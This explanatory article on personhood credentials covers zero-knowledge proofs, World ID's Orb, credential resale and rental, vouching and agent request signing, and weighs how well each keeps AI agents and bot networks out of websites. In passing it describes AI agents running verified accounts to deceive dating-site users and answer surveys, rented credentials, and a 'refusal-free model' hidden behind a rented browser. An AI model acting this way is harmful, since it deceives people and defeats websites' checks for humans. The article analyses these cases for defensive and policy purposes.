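Proving that you know a secret without revealing it may sound impossible, but a method that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr published in 1989 shows how it can work. Suppose everyone agrees to use the numbers 5 and 23. The phone chooses 6 as its private key *x*. Its public key is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The phone and the website then do the following:

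- The phone picks a random number *k*, say 3, and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10.
- The website sends a random challenge *c*, say 2.
- The phone answers with *k* + *c* × *x*, which is 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
- The website checks that 5¹⁵ and 10 × 8² leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 19.

The website never receives the 6 and can't calculate it from the answer because it doesn't have *k*. A phone without the private key could prepare an answer to one challenge guessed in advance, but would fail on the others. With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trying every possibility, so real systems use enormous ones. More elaborate proofs of this kind, called zero-knowledge proofs, can show that the phone has the private key to some entry on a list without revealing which entry.

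The nullifier can be written as *H*(*x*, *w*), where *w* is the website's name and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Two websites receive different nullifiers from the same person and can't match them. The phone has to prove that it used its real private key in the calculation, or the person could invent a new nullifier for every account.

Losing a phone is a problem in such a system, because an issuer that kept no record of who owns which key doesn't know which one to cancel. It could give people backup codes, or make credentials expire so soon that a lost one hardly matters. But if it replaces credentials too readily, people can collect several.

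Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. But this lets each person open more accounts. To open 10,000 accounts on a website that accepts credentials from three issuers, an operator needs at least 3,334 people to cooperate, rather than 10,000.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its Orb, a device about the size of a football, photographs a person's face and irises. According to World's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns the images into a code and checks that the person has never enrolled. It then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies.

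World, formerly Worldcoin, had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. According to a press release carried by AAP (2026), more than 39 million people had joined its network by late July 2026, and Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. The company that issued the release holds about 302 million of World's WLD tokens, so it stands to gain from good news about World. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported 17.9 million World ID sign-ups in April. If both figures count Orb verifications, enrolment hardly grew between April and late July.

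Only about 1.1 million of the users were in North America, well under 1% of the population. An American website that required World ID would turn away almost everyone.

Companies have instead adopted it for particular uses. Tinder lets US users show that a real person is behind their profile, and since 18 October 2026 Zoom's business customers have been able to use it on video calls. The Zoom feature compares the Orb's photo of a person with a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's video. The badge lasts 24 hours after a check by default, but employers can extend that to 30 days, so it may show only that someone passed a check on that account last week.

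The early partners include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm had also bought World's tokens, and that World named no bank as a customer. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of wider demand.

World also offers easier checks. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) describes one that uses only a phone and another that uses government documents. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that World rates its selfie check as the least reliable, official ID as better and the Orb as best. A website that accepts "World ID" without specifying which check it requires may get little more protection than any other selfie check would provide.

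### Regulators' objections to the Orb

Several regulators have ordered World to stop scanning people or delete its data. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found World's collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had obtained people's consent by offering them tokens. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission ordered it to stop for a similar reason. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project, though Adler and colleagues note that some earlier restrictions on World have been lifted.

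World's product chief, Tiago Sada, replies that people don't have to give the company their photo and that everything is "open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). That addresses the fear of a central store of photographs, but the system must still keep something derived from each scan to recognise a person who comes back. Sada's reply also doesn't answer the Kenyan and Philippine objection that poor people may agree to a scan because they need the money. *Paying for iris scans*, by the American privacy group EPIC, adds that most people don't read privacy policies and couldn't understand them if they did.

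### Resold and rented credentials

Paying people to enrol also creates a supply of credentials that their owners don't need. In 2023 fraudsters were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. The Chinese outlet that reported this did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

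In June 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT posted a screenshot of verified World accounts on sale from $0.50 each, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. At that price, 10,000 would cost $5,000, about as much as phone codes. The screenshot doesn't show whether buyers received working accounts or which of World's checks the accounts had passed. Fifty cents seems too little to persuade someone to visit an Orb, but someone who had already gone for the tokens might sell the account for almost nothing.

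World has tried to discourage resale of its IDs. Someone who sells their World ID can reclaim it with a second scan, so a buyer risks losing it. According to The Block, World also replaced the fixed QR codes used at sign-up with changing ones, but acknowledged that its precautions were incomplete. *World launches upgraded ID for apps, AI & business* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a redesign in April 2026 let users replace their keys and recover their accounts.

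These measures work better against selling credentials than against renting them out. An owner who gets paid every month has no reason to reclaim the credential and can take a selfie whenever a website asks for one. Adler and colleagues expect that if websites let people use a credential without limit, "authentication farms" will emerge, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI.

The closest existing business is CAPTCHA solving, but one worker there can solve 10,000 puzzles in about 56 hours, at 20 seconds each. If a website accepts credentials from only one issuer and allows one account per credential, 10,000 accounts require 10,000 people, each of whom might report the operator or ask for more money.

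### Vouching by existing members

A website can also ask its members to confirm that a newcomer is real. The programming forum Lobsters, for example, admits people by invitation and publishes who invited whom. This costs no money and requires no documents, but it excludes people who don't know any members.

Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have only one account. Adler and colleagues point out that a person with several separate circles of friends might get a credential through each. An operator's accounts can also vouch for one another. If every account may invite three others a month, one dishonest member can have 16,384 accounts after seven months.

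A website can slow this down by limiting invitations and penalising members whose guests misbehave. It can also start with people it has met. At a "pseudonym party", everyone who wants a credential gathers in person, so nobody has to show a document. Such systems have stayed small. Proof of Humanity, one of the better known, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

### Agents that sign their requests

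Some agents carry a credential of their own, which identifies them as agents. ChatGPT's agent signs the requests it sends to websites using a scheme called Web Bot Auth, which works much like the authentication of email senders:

1. OpenAI publishes a public key at a fixed web address and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. The agent adds a signature to each request, along with the web address of OpenAI's keys and a random value that helps to prevent someone from copying the signature and using it again.
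3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

The programmer Simon Willison calls this a "rock-solid" way to identify the agent's traffic. Older methods check a program's stated name, which any other program can copy, or its network address. Lists of addresses, such as the one Anthropic publishes for its crawlers, need updating whenever the addresses change.

A valid signature identifies the company that holds the key, which may not be the agent's operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first signed agents, including ChatGPT's agent and two services that rent out browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Customers control what the rented browsers do. On the page for its own browser service, Cloudflare labels this "intermediary" access, as opposed to "direct" access by the company itself. A customer could connect a refusal-free model to a rented browser, and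 the signature would still be valid. But the website could complain to the rental company, which knows who its customer is.

A missing signature does not show that a visitor is human. People's browsers don't sign requests this way, and an agent's operator can leave the signature out. Suppose half of the 1,000 agents in the first section's example sign their requests. Of the 10,500 visitors who don't, 500 are agents, or 4.8%, compared with 9.1% of all visitors. An unsigned visitor is therefore less likely to be an agent than the average visitor, but an operator who wants to hide an agent can do so as easily as before. Blocking everyone without a signature would shut out all 10,000 humans.

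Signatures are still useful to websites that want to admit some agents. A shop can let a signed agent buy things and be suspicious of an unsigned visitor that behaves like a machine. Operators then have a reason to sign, as long as identifying their agents doesn't get them blocked.

### An AI behind a valid credential

Even a credential that nobody can forge, steal or resell shows only that an account is linked to a person, a device or a payment. An AI may still write everything posted from that account. This is the main limit of credential tests, and better cryptography can't remove it, because the credential's owner is willing to let the AI use it.

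Adler and colleagues describe someone who opens one verified account on a dating site and has an AI agent use it to deceive people. They argue that a scammer with one profile will do less harm than one with many, and that a website that catches the scammer can keep them from coming back. A banned operator can return for 29 cents if the site relies on phone codes, but has to find another person if it requires a personhood credential.

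This is a good reply where the harm depends on having many accounts, as it did with fox8, but it is weaker where a few are enough, as in the election polls that Westwood examined. Fraudsters reportedly asked $30 for an iris scan in 2023. At that price, the 52 credentials that could have changed the leader in any of those polls would cost $1,560. A limit on accounts would matter even less for CopyCop, because the network publishes on its own websites.

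Paid surveys have a similar problem even without fraudsters. A real person with a genuine passport can join a survey panel once and have an agent answer every survey. The panel company's identity checks give the right result, but its customers receive answers written by a language model. To detect this, the company would need a process test or some other check on the answers.

A website could repeatedly ask people to prove that they are present. Each check makes renting a credential more expensive, since the owner has to be available, but it interrupts honest users. The owner can still pass the check and then let the agent continue writing. Adler and colleagues suggest also looking for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

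Whether this matters depends on what the website is trying to protect. A concert promoter who wants to sell each fan no more than four tickets doesn't need to know whether the fan or an agent filled in the form. World is launching a tool for this, and is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a person approved an agent's action. People on a dating site or in a discussion forum usually care who wrote the message, which a credential can't show.

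Credentials could still make it easier to use agents openly. Adler and colleagues propose letting a person attach their credential to an agent, so that a website knows someone is accountable for it without learning their name. A blind person's agent, for example, would no longer have to pass as an ordinary visitor. World made a similar argument in October 2026, saying that websites may block useful agents without such a system, and cited Amazon's blocking of an agent called Muse shortly after its launch. World would profit from such a system because it charges apps a fee for proving that their users are human, but the argument doesn't depend on using World's version.

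### Privacy, exclusion and control

Critics fear that proving you are a person will end anonymity online. In theory, personhood credentials avoid much of this problem, because neither the issuer nor the websites can use them to link a person's accounts. But websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask for a photo of a passport on the pretext of renewing the credential. Few users can check the cryptography. Someone living under a repressive government may reasonably stay silent even if they only suspect that officials can trace what they write.

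Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse. If AI accounts overwhelm websites, the sites may demand full legal identification, as China's authorities proposed in 2024 to do through a national system. That is a good argument for personhood credentials over passport uploads, but a weaker one for requiring the credentials where a small forum could manage with moderators and limits on new accounts. Adler and two other lead authors worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, companies whose products contribute to the problem, though the paper endorses no particular system.

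The exclusion objection is harder to answer, since every credential leaves someone out. Biometric systems can reach people without documents, because nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints. But scanners may be less accurate for some groups, and many people refuse to use them. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several kinds of credential and requiring them only for extra features. That helps people who would otherwise lose access to a service altogether, but not those who can post without a credential and find that readers assume they are bots.

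A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and a government could deny credentials to its opponents. Independent audits and competition between issuers would reduce both risks. World has published the design of the Orb, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a particular device matches it.

Personhood credentials can keep spammers from replacing banned accounts, but this also gives websites more power over everyone else. If a website bans someone by mistake today, they can usually open another account. They can't if the website ties each account to a personhood credential, and the nullifier that protects their identity also makes it harder for them to show the website who they are when they appeal.
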